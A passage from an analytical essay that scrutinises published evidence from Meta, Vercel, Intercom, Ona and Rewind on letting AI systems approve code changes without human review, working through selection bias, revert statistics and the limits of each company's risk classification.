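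RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible diffs after Meta moved the threshold from P25 to P50. Adams and colleagues call this an increase but give no earlier rate. The rate can exceed 50% under P50 if Meta sets the cut-off using all diffs and the eligible ones are safer than most. Among human-written diffs, 26.31% passed Verification, although the default threshold admits only 5%. Either many organisations have loosened the default, or the percentage leaves out diffs that failed earlier checks.

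The safety figures cover every diff that RADAR reviewed, including 203,570 that it did not land. Authors may have landed some of these themselves after RADAR approved them. Others presumably went to human reviewers or were abandoned, and an abandoned diff can't cause an incident. If all the reverts and incidents came from the 331,720 diffs that RADAR landed, the revert rate for those diffs would be about 54% of the ordinary rate instead of 33%, and their incident rate would be about 1/31 of the ordinary rate instead of 1/50.

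Adams and colleagues report that RADAR's median time from publishing a diff to closing it was "over 330%" lower than for human-reviewed diffs, which is impossible because no time can fall by more than 100%. DX interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster, a fall of about 70%. If the figure instead means that human-reviewed diffs took 330% longer, the fall is about 77%. The median time that a diff spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35%.

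These two results are surprising together because review time is part of the total. If the total fell by 70% and review time by only 35%, the time spent on everything else must have fallen by at least 70%. This is approximate, since medians don't add up exactly. One likely reason is that RADAR's diffs are simple and need few revisions, so they would have closed quickly even with human reviewers. Adams and colleagues try to allow for such differences by comparing changes over time in two groups of diffs. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same pace, and the researchers do not publish the full statistical model.

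Meta wanted to free reviewers for riskier diffs, but none of the study's measures shows whether reviewers read those diffs more carefully. Adams and colleagues leave the longer-term effects on review backlogs and defects that escape review to future work.

### Safe because of how RADAR chose them

Adams and colleagues conclude that systems like RADAR can ease the shortage of reviewers "without compromising production safety". They point out that RADAR's diffs cause far fewer incidents than other diffs. But this doesn't show that skipping human review is harmless, because RADAR selects diffs that would have been safer than most anyway.

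Suppose that ordinary diffs cause 100 incidents per 100,000, and that the diffs RADAR selects would cause 1 per 100,000 with human review and 2 without it. Skipping review then doubles the incidents from RADAR's diffs, yet their rate is still one-fiftieth of the ordinary rate. Meta would see the same ratio if review would have prevented none of these incidents, so it can't tell from the ratio whether skipping review caused any.

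Selection alone can produce a large difference in incident rates. In Meta's 2023 test, human review was standard for all diffs, but the half that the best model rated safest had about one-eighth of the incident rate of the other half. RADAR adds stricter thresholds for many sources, bans on sensitive code, the runbooks' records, and a language model that favours deletions, logging and tests. Together these would have to cut the rate by a further factor of about six to reach one-fiftieth, which seems plausible.

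Selection would also produce the gap between reverts and incidents. The risk score was trained on incidents, not reverts, so choosing diffs by that score should reduce incidents much more than reverts, as it did. Selection may not be the whole explanation, since engineers also revert some diffs as a precaution.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta does not assign diffs to RADAR at random and that the safety figures are not a causal estimate. They also consider whether automated review stops engineers from learning about each other's code, and judge the trade-off favourable for now, partly because RADAR's diffs are "qualitatively different" from those that people typically review. That is a reasonable defence of the trade-off, but because of the same difference, we can learn little about human review by comparing the two groups' incident rates. The code-freeze model of Mockus and colleagues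 had the same problem in reverse, since extra reviewers were associated with more incidents without causing them.

### Comparing changes of equal risk

It would be better to compare diffs that RADAR approved with diffs that had the same risk scores but were reviewed by people. Vercel, a web-hosting company, makes this kind of comparison in *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. Its engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped human review and 2 of the 513 that people reviewed.

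Meta could go further by randomly choosing which of the diffs RADAR approves also need a human reviewer. Mockus and colleagues explain that controlled experiments are rare in research on software quality because a serious incident can be prohibitively expensive. But Meta has run one on more than 15,000 of its riskiest diffs, in which Paraspatki and colleagues tested the effect of assigning an extra reviewer. Adding a reviewer is easier to justify than removing one, and a RADAR trial would also only add reviewers, because RADAR has already removed them from the diffs it approves.

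Incidents are so rare that such a trial would have difficulty measuring them. If ordinary diffs still cause incidents at the 2023 rate, RADAR's diffs cause about one per 30,000. Meta would need roughly 700,000 diffs in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, and RADAR had reviewed fewer than that in total. Reverts are more common, so a trial could detect a change in their rate much sooner.

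### The experts' verdict

Adams and colleagues give a more direct reply in a footnote. Domain experts examined every incident and judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This is the right comparison because it considers what would have happened if a person had read the same diffs. If the experts were right, skipping human review caused no additional incidents.

The footnote is hard to evaluate because it omits the number of incidents and the experts' method. At the 2023 rate, 535,290 ordinary diffs would have caused about 900 incidents, and one-fiftieth of that is about 18. Faults tend to seem more obvious in hindsight, which should have made the experts too ready to say that a reviewer would have caught them. But the experts were presumably Meta employees judging Meta's own system, which may have biased them the other way.

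The experts' verdict that reviewers would have caught none of the 18 is surprising if reviewers are any good. If reviewers catch 30% of defects, as in the earlier examples, the chance of missing all 18 is less than 1 in 500. If they catch 10%, the chance is about 15%. Perhaps the review agent had already stopped the diffs whose faults were visible in the edited lines, leaving faults that depended on code elsewhere, like the billing job that called the discount calculator. Meta could test the verdict by mixing the faulty diffs with harmless ones, giving them to reviewers who don't know which are which, and counting how many faulty ones they stop. The verdict also covers only incidents, not reverts or lesser faults.

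A better argument for RADAR doesn't require a comparison group. Reviewing the unread diffs could have prevented at most the incidents those diffs caused. Suppose all 18 incidents came from the 331,720 diffs that RADAR landed. At $50 per review, having people read those diffs would cost about $16.6 million. That is over $900,000 per incident prevented if reviewers caught all 18, and about $3 million if they caught 30%. Unless such incidents cost Meta millions of dollars each, preventing them probably doesn't justify paying for those reviews.

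This argument uses the absolute number of incidents, so it works even if selection explains the whole ratio. But Adams and colleagues published only the ratio, and the figure of 18 is inferred from a rate measured in 2023. The argument could also fail if a single unread diff caused a disaster that cost more than all the reviews would have.

### Moving the threshold from P25 to P50

Adams and colleagues also argue that safety stayed stable when Meta relaxed the threshold from P25 to P50, and infer that a team can admit more low-risk diffs without a proportional increase in incidents. They cite the same one-third and one-fiftieth figures as before, which pool diffs from the whole period. They don't give separate rates for before and after the threshold change, so readers can't check whether the rates changed.

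Separate rates would not be enough to isolate the effect of the looser threshold either. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta may have been adding new sources of diffs, altering its models or revising its checks at the same time. If the review agent improved in the same month, that improvement could have hidden harm from the looser threshold.

Reporting RADAR's incident rate relative to that of other diffs creates another problem. Relaxing the threshold moves a middle band of diffs from people to RADAR. These diffs are riskier than the ones RADAR already handled and safer than the ones people keep, so moving them raises the average incident rate of both groups. Suppose that 400,000 diffs are split by risk into four bands of 100,000, which cause 5, 15, 40 and 340 incidents, and that RADAR takes every diff under its threshold.

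| | Threshold at P25 | Threshold at P50 |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR's diffs: incidents per 100,000 | 5 | 10 |
| Other diffs: incidents per 100,000 | 132 | 190 |
| RADAR's rate relative to other diffs | 1/26 | 1/19 |

RADAR's incident rate doubles, but its rate relative to other diffs rises by only about 40%. Total incidents stay at 400 because the example assumes that skipping review causes no extra incidents. If reviewers had been preventing a quarter of the incidents in the second band, that band would have 20 incidents instead of 15 once they stopped reading its diffs. RADAR's rate would then be 12.5 per 100,000, about 1/15 of the rate for other diffs, and it would still look very safe.

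To find out whether the wider threshold is safe, Meta would have to study the diffs between P25 and P50 separately. It could let RADAR approve a random half of them, have people review the rest, and compare how often engineers revert diffs from each half.

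## Vercel: a language model that sorts pull requests into high and low risk

Meta's years of recorded incidents allowed it to train a risk score. Vercel instead asks a general-purpose language model, with no further training, what kind of change each pull request makes, and uses the answer to decide whether a person must approve it. The evidence on how well this works comes from the company's own staff, in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026). The repository holds Vercel's marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow, dashboards and internal tools. It receives more than 400 pull requests a week, and until recently a person had to approve every one.

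That requirement was slow and seemed to achieve little. Pull requests waited 29 hours on average between being ready for review and merging. Reviewers approved more than half of them without a comment, and rubber-stamped 18% in under five minutes. These figures make it likely that *s*, the share of defects a reviewer catches, was low for routine changes, but they don't show that mandatory review "was already theater", as Phamous and colleagues conclude. A silent approval can follow a careful reading that found nothing, and authors may take more care when they know a colleague will look.

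### What the two labels mean

The classifier uses Google's Gemini model, which reads the edited lines, title and description of each pull request and labels it HIGH or LOW. HIGH covers authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure. LOW covers interface changes, styling, tests, documentation, refactors (rearranging code without changing what it does) and features behind a switched-off flag. Other companies define high and low risk differently.

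These labels describe a change's subject matter and don't predict failure. The HIGH list is mostly a proxy for *L*, the loss if a change goes wrong, whereas Meta's score estimates *p*, the chance that it does. Vercel's list would send the login change from the earlier example to a human reader, and a ranking by probability alone would not. But the list could also label a large rewrite of a dashboard LOW.

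Two of the LOW categories are less safe than they sound. A refactor is meant to leave the code's behavior unchanged, but a faulty one changes it. Code behind a switched-off flag is harmless when it merges, but it goes live when someone turns the flag on, and by then perhaps nobody except the author has read it.

A LOW label also doesn't mean that the change works. Phamous and colleagues divide review into alignment (agreeing on what to build) and verification (confirming that it works). They argue that most changes in a mature codebase need only verification, which AI does well. But the Vercel classifier they describe only sorts changes, whereas Meta's review agent looks for bugs in the edited lines. Vercel's classifier would correctly label a styling edit LOW even if it made the text unreadable, so the author and the automated tests still have to verify the change.

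Two fixed rules bypass the model. A pull request that touches 100 or more files is always HIGH, and a person must always review edits to protected paths, which the team lists in a file called CODEOWNERS along with the people responsible for them. The first rule would send people even the kind of scripted renaming that Meta lands automatically. The second works only for paths that someone has listed. If the model fails or returns an invalid answer, the pull request goes to a person. Because the classifier reads text written by contributors, who could try to manipulate it, Vercel limits its output to a fixed format with two possible labels and never auto-approves changes from untrusted contributors.

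### Evidence first, label last

The model must fill in four fields in a fixed order: exact quotes from the edited lines, a rationale, a list of what changed, and the risk level. A language model writes one token at a time, so putting the risk level last lets it depend on the quotes instead of being justified by them afterwards. Phamous and colleagues write that this order forces the model to reason about the code before classifying it, so that it bases its decision on the edit and not on the pull request's title.

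There is little experimental evidence that putting the justification before the verdict makes a model more accurate. Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, had two models pick the better of two answers in 1,500 comparisons where human preferences were known. Asking for criteria and quoted evidence before the verdict barely changed how often the models agreed with people (76.0% against 75.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 75.6% against 75.8% for GPT-5). Singh also notes that when a model reasons before it answers, the order of its visible output doesn't show when it settled on the verdict. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), a study of fact-checking with three small models, putting the justification first raised accuracy by about three percentage points in two models and lowered it by 1.5 points in the third.

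Quoting may help more with code than with these tasks. It also lets an engineer who doubts a label check which lines the model relied on and whether it overlooked others. Singh found that agreement with people fell by four to six points when a second model call had to decide from the quotes alone. Vercel avoids this problem because its model still has the whole change as input when it produces the label.

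The model defaults to LOW if it finds no evidence of risk in the code. The team tuned it to prefer false HIGHs to false LOWs, because a false HIGH leads to one unnecessary review, while a false LOW lets risky code be released unread. This preference must therefore apply only when the edited lines contain some sign of danger.

Defaulting to LOW is a problem for changes whose danger lies elsewhere in the codebase, as in the earlier example of deleting a discount calculator that a billing job still used. The model would find nothing alarming to quote, so its bias toward false alarms would have no effect.

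### The security changes labeled LOW

The classifier labels 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes as HIGH risk, compared with 0.2% of styling changes and 0.4% of documentation changes. These percentages show how often the model flags each type of change, so they differ from recall as defined earlier, which is the share of harmful changes flagged.

The remaining 7% and 8% become candidates for auto-approval unless they touch a protected path or 100 files. If the repository received 25 security changes a week, the classifier would label two of them LOW, or about 100 a year. Nearly 60 of those would merge unread if engineers asked for reviews as often as they did for other low-risk changes.

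Whether that matters depends on what those changes are. Some may be harmless changes in a dangerous category, such as a reworded message on the login page, and LOW is the right label for these. Others may be risky changes that were wrongly labeled LOW. Phamous and colleagues don't break these changes down, and the surest way to find out would be for people to read a random sample of them.

To find misclassified changes, Vercel relies on an "Incorrect?" link attached to every assessment. When an engineer clicks it, the team reviews the case and adds it to the test examples if the classifier was wrong. This probably finds false HIGHs more easily than false LOWs. An author waiting for an unnecessary review has a reason to click the link, but when the classifier wrongly passes a change, the author may be the only person who sees the label and has just avoided a delay. The test examples could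 therefore push the classifier towards LOW over time, against the team's stated preference.

### Three phases and the rules for stopping

Vercel introduced the system in three phases. In the first, which was close to shadow mode, the classifier labeled every pull request, but the labels appeared only as an informational check that didn't affect merging. The team compared the labels with its own risk assessments and rewrote the prompt for about three weeks until the accuracy was good enough. This accuracy measures how well the classifier agrees with the team, not how well it predicts incidents. It is also somewhat inflated if the team measured it on the same pull requests it used to improve the prompt.

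In the second phase, the system posted the label and its rationale as a comment on each pull request, and engineers could dispute the label. In the third phase, it approved LOW changes without a human reviewer, while HIGH changes got a warning and still needed one. Engineers could ask for a review of any change.

Before starting, the team agreed to end the experiment if any of three things happened:

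- The revert rate rose above 5.1%, three times the baseline of 1.7%.
- Rollbacks, in which engineers restore an earlier version of the live service, exceeded 7.2 a week, also described as three times the baseline.
- Team sentiment turned negative.

Setting the limits in advance made it harder to explain away a bad result, but the limits were loose. At 400 pull requests a week, the revert rule allowed reverts to rise from about 7 a week to about 20. If 58% of pull requests merged unreviewed, nearly 6% of those would have to be reverted, on top of the usual reverts, before the rule ended the experiment. The rule could have caught a very large increase in faults among low-risk changes, but not a doubling or tripling.

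The workflow reached none of the limits and is now permanent. Vercel is extending it to more repositories through the same three phases. Its open-source work raises a different problem, because people outside the company write many of the changes. In *PRs NOT Welcome*, MacManus (2026) describes how Vercel set up agents to deal with almost 800 open pull requests in its AI SDK, a public toolkit for developers. He writes that a person typically still merges the changes in such pipelines.

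Taylor, who heads governance, risk and compliance at Vercel, helped design the system. She and her co-authors argue that compliance rules require a consistent, documented process for approving changes, but not specifically a colleague's review. They add that 52% of approvals used to have no documentation, whereas every change now has a written risk assessment. This improves the records, but the assessment records why a change seemed low-risk. An auditor still couldn't learn from it whether anyone had checked that the change worked.

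### How many changes skip review

Phamous and colleagues report that an agent now reviews and merges 58% of the repository's pull requests, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. During the experiment, 671 low-risk changes skipped review and 513 were reviewed anyway, so 57% of *low-risk* changes went unreviewed. The share of all changes could be that high only if hardly any were high-risk, yet the team counted 261 high-risk changes in one stage alone. If those came from the same period, about 46% of all changes went unreviewed. The 58% may come from a later period, or it may be a share of low-risk changes only.

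The average time to merge fell by 62%, from 29 hours to 10.9. The median was 0.5 hours for changes that skipped review and 2.3 hours for reviewed ones. Much of the gain came from the slowest cases. At the 90th percentile, unreviewed changes merged 58.3 hours sooner. Active authors merged an average of 3.8 pull requests a week, up from 2.6. Better coding tools could explain part of that rise, and there was no comparison group.

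Engineers now merge when they finish instead of when a reviewer is online, so the busiest merging hours moved from 2–4pm to 6–10pm Pacific time, and the share of merges at weekends rose by 6.3 percentage points. This is convenient for authors, but faults reach users when fewer colleagues are around to notice them, which is why Meta freezes code at weekends.

### What zero reverts in 671 changes can prove

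Engineers reverted none of the 671 unreviewed changes. A clean record doesn't mean that the risk is zero, and a short calculation gives the largest risk that is still plausible. Suppose that each change has the same chance *p* of a revert, independently of the others. The chance that engineers revert none of *n* changes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. By the usual 95% convention, a value of *p* is too high to be plausible if it would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest plausible *p* therefore satisfies

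(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 671 changes it gives 0.45%, or about one revert in 224 changes. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to surgeons' reports of keyhole operations with no catastrophic injuries to blood vessels. The highest true risk compatible with these reports ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the number of operations.

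Vercel reports a higher bound of 0.6%, using the Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion. With no failures, the upper bound in NIST's *Confidence intervals* simplifies to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), where *z* is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. This gives 3.84/674.84, or 0.57%. It exceeds 0.45% mainly because a two-sided interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end instead of 5%. Both bounds are below the 1% safety threshold the team had set for these changes.

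At 400 pull requests a week, 58% of them unreviewed, a revert rate of 0.45% would mean about one bad unreviewed change a week. The experiment can't rule that out. To lower the upper bound to 0.1%, Vercel would need about 3,000 unreviewed changes without a revert, which would take three months.

Phamous and colleagues describe the 513 reviewed low-risk changes as a control group with "the same revert rate" as the unreviewed ones. Engineers reverted two of the reviewed changes (0.39%) and none of the 671 unreviewed changes. Two reverts are too few to show whether the rates differ. If the unreviewed changes had a true revert rate of 0.39%, the chance of seeing no reverts in 671 would be (1 − 0.0039)⁶⁷¹, or about 7%, and that calculation treats 0.39% as exact even though it rests on two reverts. If review made no difference and the two reverts fell at random among the 1,184 changes, both would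 be in the reviewed group about 19% of the time.

The rule of three also doesn't use anything known before the count began. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that such knowledge is especially valuable when nothing has gone wrong yet, and that a deliberately cautious bound can be counterproductive. Here the obvious source is the reviewed changes. Pooling the two groups gives 2 reverts in 1,184, or 0.17%, which is probably a better single estimate for the unreviewed changes than 0% or 0.45%.

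### Who asked for a review

Pooling assumes that the two groups are alike, but engineers chose which changes to have reviewed. They had more reason to ask for a review when they felt unsure about an edit, so the reviewed group probably contained more doubtful changes and would have had more reverts even without review. The bias could also run the other way if the most careful engineers ask for the most reviews. Randomly choosing which low-risk changes get reviewed would remove this bias, but Vercel would need about 6,000 changes in each group, or at least 30 weeks of pull requests, to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the revert rate from 0.39%.

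### What reverts miss

Reverts reveal only some faults. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking three things about any "zero events" result: how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Vercel followed enough changes to be informative, but it looked mainly for reverts and rollbacks, and Phamous and colleagues don't say how long they watched each change.

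Developers often repair a fault with a new change and leave the old one in place. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, traced such repairs in popular open-source projects. Within 30 days, 4.5% of merged pull requests by AI agents had a later fix, and half of those fixes came after the first week. In a comparison of agents and people over the same period, the rates were 3.7% and 2.3%. Even at the human rate, about 16 of Vercel's 671 unreviewed changes would have needed a fix, and none of those fixes would appear in the revert count. Low-risk changes should need fewer fixes, but there could still be a fair number of faults with zero reverts.

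Revert rates also depend heavily on how researchers count reverts. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found a 90-day revert rate of 11.5% for human pull requests in public repositories, nearly seven times Vercel's baseline. Kraishan searched for revert-style messages among later commits to each pull request's most-edited file. This method misses faulty code that someone rewrote without such a message, and it may also count reverts of other changes to the same file.

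Vercel's reviewers formally requested changes on 0.9% of low-risk pull requests, which the company presents as a sign that engineers agree with the classifier. But reviewers could request changes only on the pull requests they reviewed. If the 0.9% refers to all 1,184 low-risk pull requests, it amounts to about 11 requests among the 513 reviewed, or 2%. At that rate, reviewers would have objected to about 14 of the 671 that skipped review. Some of those objections would have concerned design rather than defects, and the reviewed changes were probably the more doubtful ones, so the number of defects reviewers would have flagged is probably lower.

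Even so, the numbers support Vercel's decision better than they support its claim that review made no difference. At the pessimistic revert rate of 0.45%, with reviews that cost $50 and reviewers who catch 30% of defects, compulsory review of low-risk changes would pay for itself only if the average reverted change did more than about $37,000 of damage. That much damage is implausible for documentation and styling changes but plausible for a "refactor" of the sign-up flow, and the single LOW label covers both.

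### Where the reviewers' time went

Vercel, unlike Meta, published figures on what happened to the changes that people still had to read.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per reviewer each week | 13 | just over 5 |
| Hours to first review, large high-risk changes | 24.7 | 9.0 |
| High-risk changes approved with a rubber stamp | 12.4% | 11.9% |
| High-risk reviews that raised a security concern | 6.3% | 27.2% |

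The faster first review is the most straightforward gain, since a shorter queue should mean a shorter wait, but it doesn't show that reviewers read more carefully. Although they had less than half their former load, the rate of rubber-stamping hardly changed, and about one high-risk change in eight still got a cursory approval. Reviews of small high-risk changes did become deeper, with a Cohen's *d* of 0.44. This is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread, and it means roughly that the average later review was deeper than two-thirds of the earlier ones.

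The cause of the fourfold rise in security concerns is uncertain. Phamous and colleagues attribute the better reviews to reviewers having fewer pull requests to process. The warning comment could also explain the rise, because it tells reviewers that a change is dangerous and why, and someone who has just read the word "security" is more likely to write about it. The 27.2% comes from 261 high-risk changes in what the team calls "stage 2". If stage 2 is the second phase of the rollout, when labels were visible but every change still needed a reviewer, a lighter workload can't explain the rise. Phamous and colleagues also don't report how many of the concerns were justified or led to a fix, so we can't tell from the figures whether *s* went up.

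Rollbacks fell from 2.8 to 1.9 a week. The team traced each one to the pull request that triggered it, and none came from an auto-approved change. Only one rollback followed an incident. The incident came from an edit to a redirect in the middleware, the code that handles requests before they reach a page. The classifier had labeled that change HIGH, and a person had reviewed and approved it.

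## Intercom, Ona, Rewind and Mirage: four definitions of a low-risk change

Vercel's classifier sorts changes by subject matter. Intercom, Ona, Rewind and Mirage define low risk differently, and a change that one of them would approve automatically might need human review at another. The evidence again comes from the companies' own accounts, and none has published a randomised trial.

### Where each company draws the line

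Mirage uses a list of file paths to determine whether a person must review a change. Anyone can check how the list applies to a change but, like the lists that Meta's experts drew up for code freezes, it doesn't account for what the change does.

Ona, which sells AI agents for software development, spent two weeks noting which pull requests human reviewers approved without comment, then based a policy on them. Stark (2026) lists the policy's six conditions in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*. A low-risk change has fewer than 1,000 changed lines and does not touch protobuf files (which define the messages that services exchange), database migrations, infrastructure settings, login and permission logic, or audit logging and monitoring. An AI agent applies these conditions and also reviews the code, so it can send a change to a person even if it meets all six.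 Authors can't classify their own changes because they would have a reason to game the system.

Rewind backs up other companies' data. *Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) describes how more than a dozen AI reviewers examine each change in parallel. Each looks for one kind of problem, such as a security hole, a dangerous migration or a test that doesn't check the new behavior, and attaches a severity and a confidence score to each finding. An ordinary program, which Rewind can test like any other code, then converts the findings into a risk label and a verdict. Changes to some paths always need review by a person, including those for secrets, encryption and the rules on who may approve changes. AI proposed the list of these paths for each repository, and staff corrected it.

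The last step at Rewind is therefore predictable, but the program will approve a faulty change if the fault is outside the protected paths and no AI reviewer notices it.

Intercom, a customer-service software company, also divides the review among sub-agents, according to *AI is approving our pull requests*. They check the description of the problem, whether the edit matches it, safety, logic and the company's own coding practices, and trace how other code uses the edited lines. The system won't approve a change that is too big, too complex or too broad, and tells the author to break it up. Intercom doesn't publish a line limit.

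### Three changes under the four policies

The three changes below are the companies' own examples. North uses the migration and the client library to argue that size is misleading, and Intercom uses the text edit to show how thorough its agent is. The examples help show where the policies differ, but they are too few and too carefully chosen to show which policy is best. "Inferred" marks an outcome that the published policy doesn't determine.

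| | Mirage | Ona | Rewind | Intercom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-line migration that locks a large table | Person, if the list covers migrations (inferred) | Person | High risk, but perhaps no person (inferred) | Depends on the agent noticing (inferred) |
| 3,000-line regenerated client library | Depends on its path (inferred) | Person | Automatic approval (inferred) | Refused until split (inferred) |
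| One-line text edit that contradicts a validation rule | Automatic approval (inferred) | Automatic approval unless the agent notices (inferred) | Depends on the reviewers noticing (inferred) | Flagged in a test |

One example is a migration, a change to a database's structure, that adds an index to speed up searches of a table with 50 million rows. Building the index can lock the table, which stops everything that needs it from working. Ona sends all migrations to a person. At Rewind, a finding about the lock would raise the label to high risk, but North writes that only protected paths, oversized changes and an engineer's request send a change to a human reviewer. Other findings go back to the author as requests for a fix.

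If the author then rewrites the migration to avoid the lock, Rewind's bot by default checks only whether the author has resolved the earlier findings. It might approve the new version without a colleague reading it, and it could miss a new fault in the fix unless the author asks for a full review.

At Intercom, the migration is too small to trigger the size rule. Its danger depends on how many rows the table has, which the code usually doesn't show. An agent could trace every use of the table without finding out that it is huge, so it would need to check the live database or flag every index.

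The client library is code that other programs use to call a service, and a tool regenerates it whenever the service's interface changes. Ona's line limit means a person must review the regenerated code, though they will probably learn little from reading 3,000 lines that nobody wrote. The change falls under Rewind's cap of about 10,000 lines, and North considers such a change practically riskless. Intercom would probably ask the author to split it, which makes little sense if half a client library doesn't work. Meta's practice of approving a script once and then trusting its output fits this case better. The change still carries some risk, because a new interface might drop a field that older code reads.

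The text edit, which Intercom doesn't quote, might tell people signing up that a password needs at least 8 characters when the validation rule rejects anything under 12. The edit meets all six of Ona's conditions and probably wouldn't touch a path on Mirage's list. A reviewer could catch the contradiction only by comparing the text with code elsewhere. Intercom's agent caught it in a test on old pull requests, and staff at first assumed the agent was wrong. Intercom writes that the agent catches such faults "consistently, every time", but one example can't establish that. Mirage's weekly retrospective or the sample of bot comments that Rewind reads each quarter might later reveal a missed fault of this kind.

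### Whether small changes are safer

Intercom and Ona favour small changes because people can check and undo them more easily. North replies that "a PR's risk has almost nothing to do with its line count", an idea he credits to the incident-management company Rootly. Rootly's *Why we got rid of our small-PR rule* describes how the company's engineers kept changes under a couple of hundred lines until AI agents began to write whole features at once. When the engineers asked agents to split the work, comments on one piece often depended on decisions in another, and reviewers had to understand the whole feature anyway.

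Both sides are partly right, because size affects the terms of the rule *p* × *L* × *s* > *C* differently. Size has little to do with *L*, the loss if a change goes wrong, as the migration shows. But it should help predict *p*, the chance of a defect, because a longer change has more places for a mistake. Size was among the strongest predictors in Meta's regression and a weaker but still useful one at Prime Video. North's two examples show that size can mislead about a particular change, but not how often it does.

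Size also affects *s*, the share of defects that a reviewer catches. Salesforce's *Scaling Code Reviews* reports that oversized changes often got superficial reviews even before AI tools made them more common. The code review guidance in the payment-card industry's security standard advises reviewers to read small amounts at a time because review is tiring. Fatigue is a reason to keep changes small for human readers. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, though North accepts that it too can lose track of a very long change.

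None of this shows that splitting a large change makes a team safer. Suppose that a 1,000-line change has a 0.4% chance of causing an incident and a 100-line change has a 0.1% chance. The large change is four times as risky as one small change, but ten small changes would together have about a 1% chance of causing an incident, two and a half times that of the large one. Splitting would have to make review or repair much better to make up for this. The pieces of a split feature may also behave differently from ordinary small changes, so a team would need an experiment to find out whether splitting helps.

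A size limit can also weaken triage. Under Ona's policy, a 2,500-line feature goes to a person, but three changes of about 830 lines each could all get automatic approval. Stark welcomes engineers writing smaller changes to avoid human review. This is an improvement if each piece makes sense alone, but perhaps nobody will look for faults in how the pieces fit together. Ona's ban on self-classification doesn't prevent this, because the author still decides how to split the work into changes.

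Rootly relies on feature flags instead, turning a new feature on for its own team first, then for a few customers, then for 10% of them, and finally for everyone. It can switch off a faulty 3,000-line feature before most users see it, but it still needs a separate recovery plan for changes that alter stored data. Rootly also keeps a human reviewer on each change and uses risk labels to show that person how much time to spend. Its argument against size limits is therefore about where reviewers should direct their attention, but North applies it to a system that removes the human reviewer.

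Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* describes a compromise used by the messaging company Customer.io, which first rates a change by the lines, files and components it touches, then raises the rating if the change affects a sensitive area such as encryption. Good tests increase confidence in a change but don't lower its complexity rating. The company reports no production incidents from more than 500 AI-approved changes over three months. This is weak evidence that the method works, because if Customer.io's changes caused incidents as rarely as Meta's did in 2023 (about one in 600), 500 ordinary changes would cause no incidents 43% of the time.

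### What the companies' figures show

Intercom approves 19.2% of its pull requests without a human reviewer, and its agent evaluates 60%. In a pilot of just over 100 AI-approved changes, engineers reverted none. By the rule of three, the true revert rate could still be as high as 3%.

Intercom reports revert rates for backend code (the part that runs on its servers) of 0.53% for AI-written changes and 5.39% for human-written ones. North cites these rates in support of AI approval, but they compare who wrote the code, not who approved it. More than 93% of Intercom's pull requests are "Agent-driven" and only 19.2% get automatic approval. If these figures and the revert rates cover the same changes, people approved at least 79% of the AI-written code, so the 0.53% rate mostly reflects human-approved code.

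The comparison between AI-written and human-written changes is also doubtful, since the few changes that people still write by hand may be the hardest or most urgent. An informative comparison would be between AI-written changes that the agent approved and AI-written changes of similar difficulty that people approved.

Intercom also observes that people had approved every product change that caused a past outage. If every change needed human approval at the time, this would be true however good the reviewers were. The observation shows that human review is fallible, but not whether the agent would have done better. Intercom's downtime from faulty changes fell by 35% while its deployments doubled, though it was altering much else about its engineering in the same nine months.

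At Ona, the median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes. Median lead time, roughly how long a change takes to ship, fell from 4.1 hours to 1.1 hours. The evidence that the bot shortened the wait is convincing because the drop began when the bot started approving changes, and the mechanism is obvious. Ona changed how it assigned reviewers at the same time, which could account for some of the fall in lead time.

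The larger claim, that output tripled, is weaker. Merged pull requests rose from 1,316 to 4,149 per four weeks, and deployments from 329 to 1,037 a week. The weekly figures are the four-week figures divided by four, so these are one result reported twice. Authors had a new reason to write smaller changes, and Stark doesn't report how much code was merged, so some of the increase may be the same work split into more pull requests. He also gives no revert or incident rates, so Ona's figures show that automatic approval is fast but not whether it is safe.

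Rewind ran its system for a week without letting it decide anything, then switched it on for some repositories. Over those two weeks, it judged about 40% of changes fit for automatic approval. Many of these only updated the version number of an internal library that Rewind had already tested. When a person also reviewed a change that the system had approved, the two agreed about 99% of the time, above the 90% that Rewind required before going live.

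That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because human reviewers approve nearly everything. Vercel's reviewers formally requested changes on only 0.9% of low-risk pull requests, so a program that approved all of them unread would also have agreed with the reviewers about 99% of the time. Rewind's reviewers could also see the bot's verdict, which may have influenced them. A better test would use changes with known faults and count how many the bot approves. North reports that Rewind simulated the bot on about 3,000 past changes to find where it would have disagreed with people, but doesn't publish the disagreements.

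Rewind has linked no reverts or incidents to a change the bot approved. At about 40 pull requests a day, one working week of live use would include roughly 80 automatic approvals, or fewer because not every repository had joined. With no failures in 80 approvals, the rule of three gives an upper bound of almost 4% on the rate of reverts or incidents, and a fault that takes a month to appear would not have been counted yet. North calls the numbers directional.

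### What SOC 2 asks for

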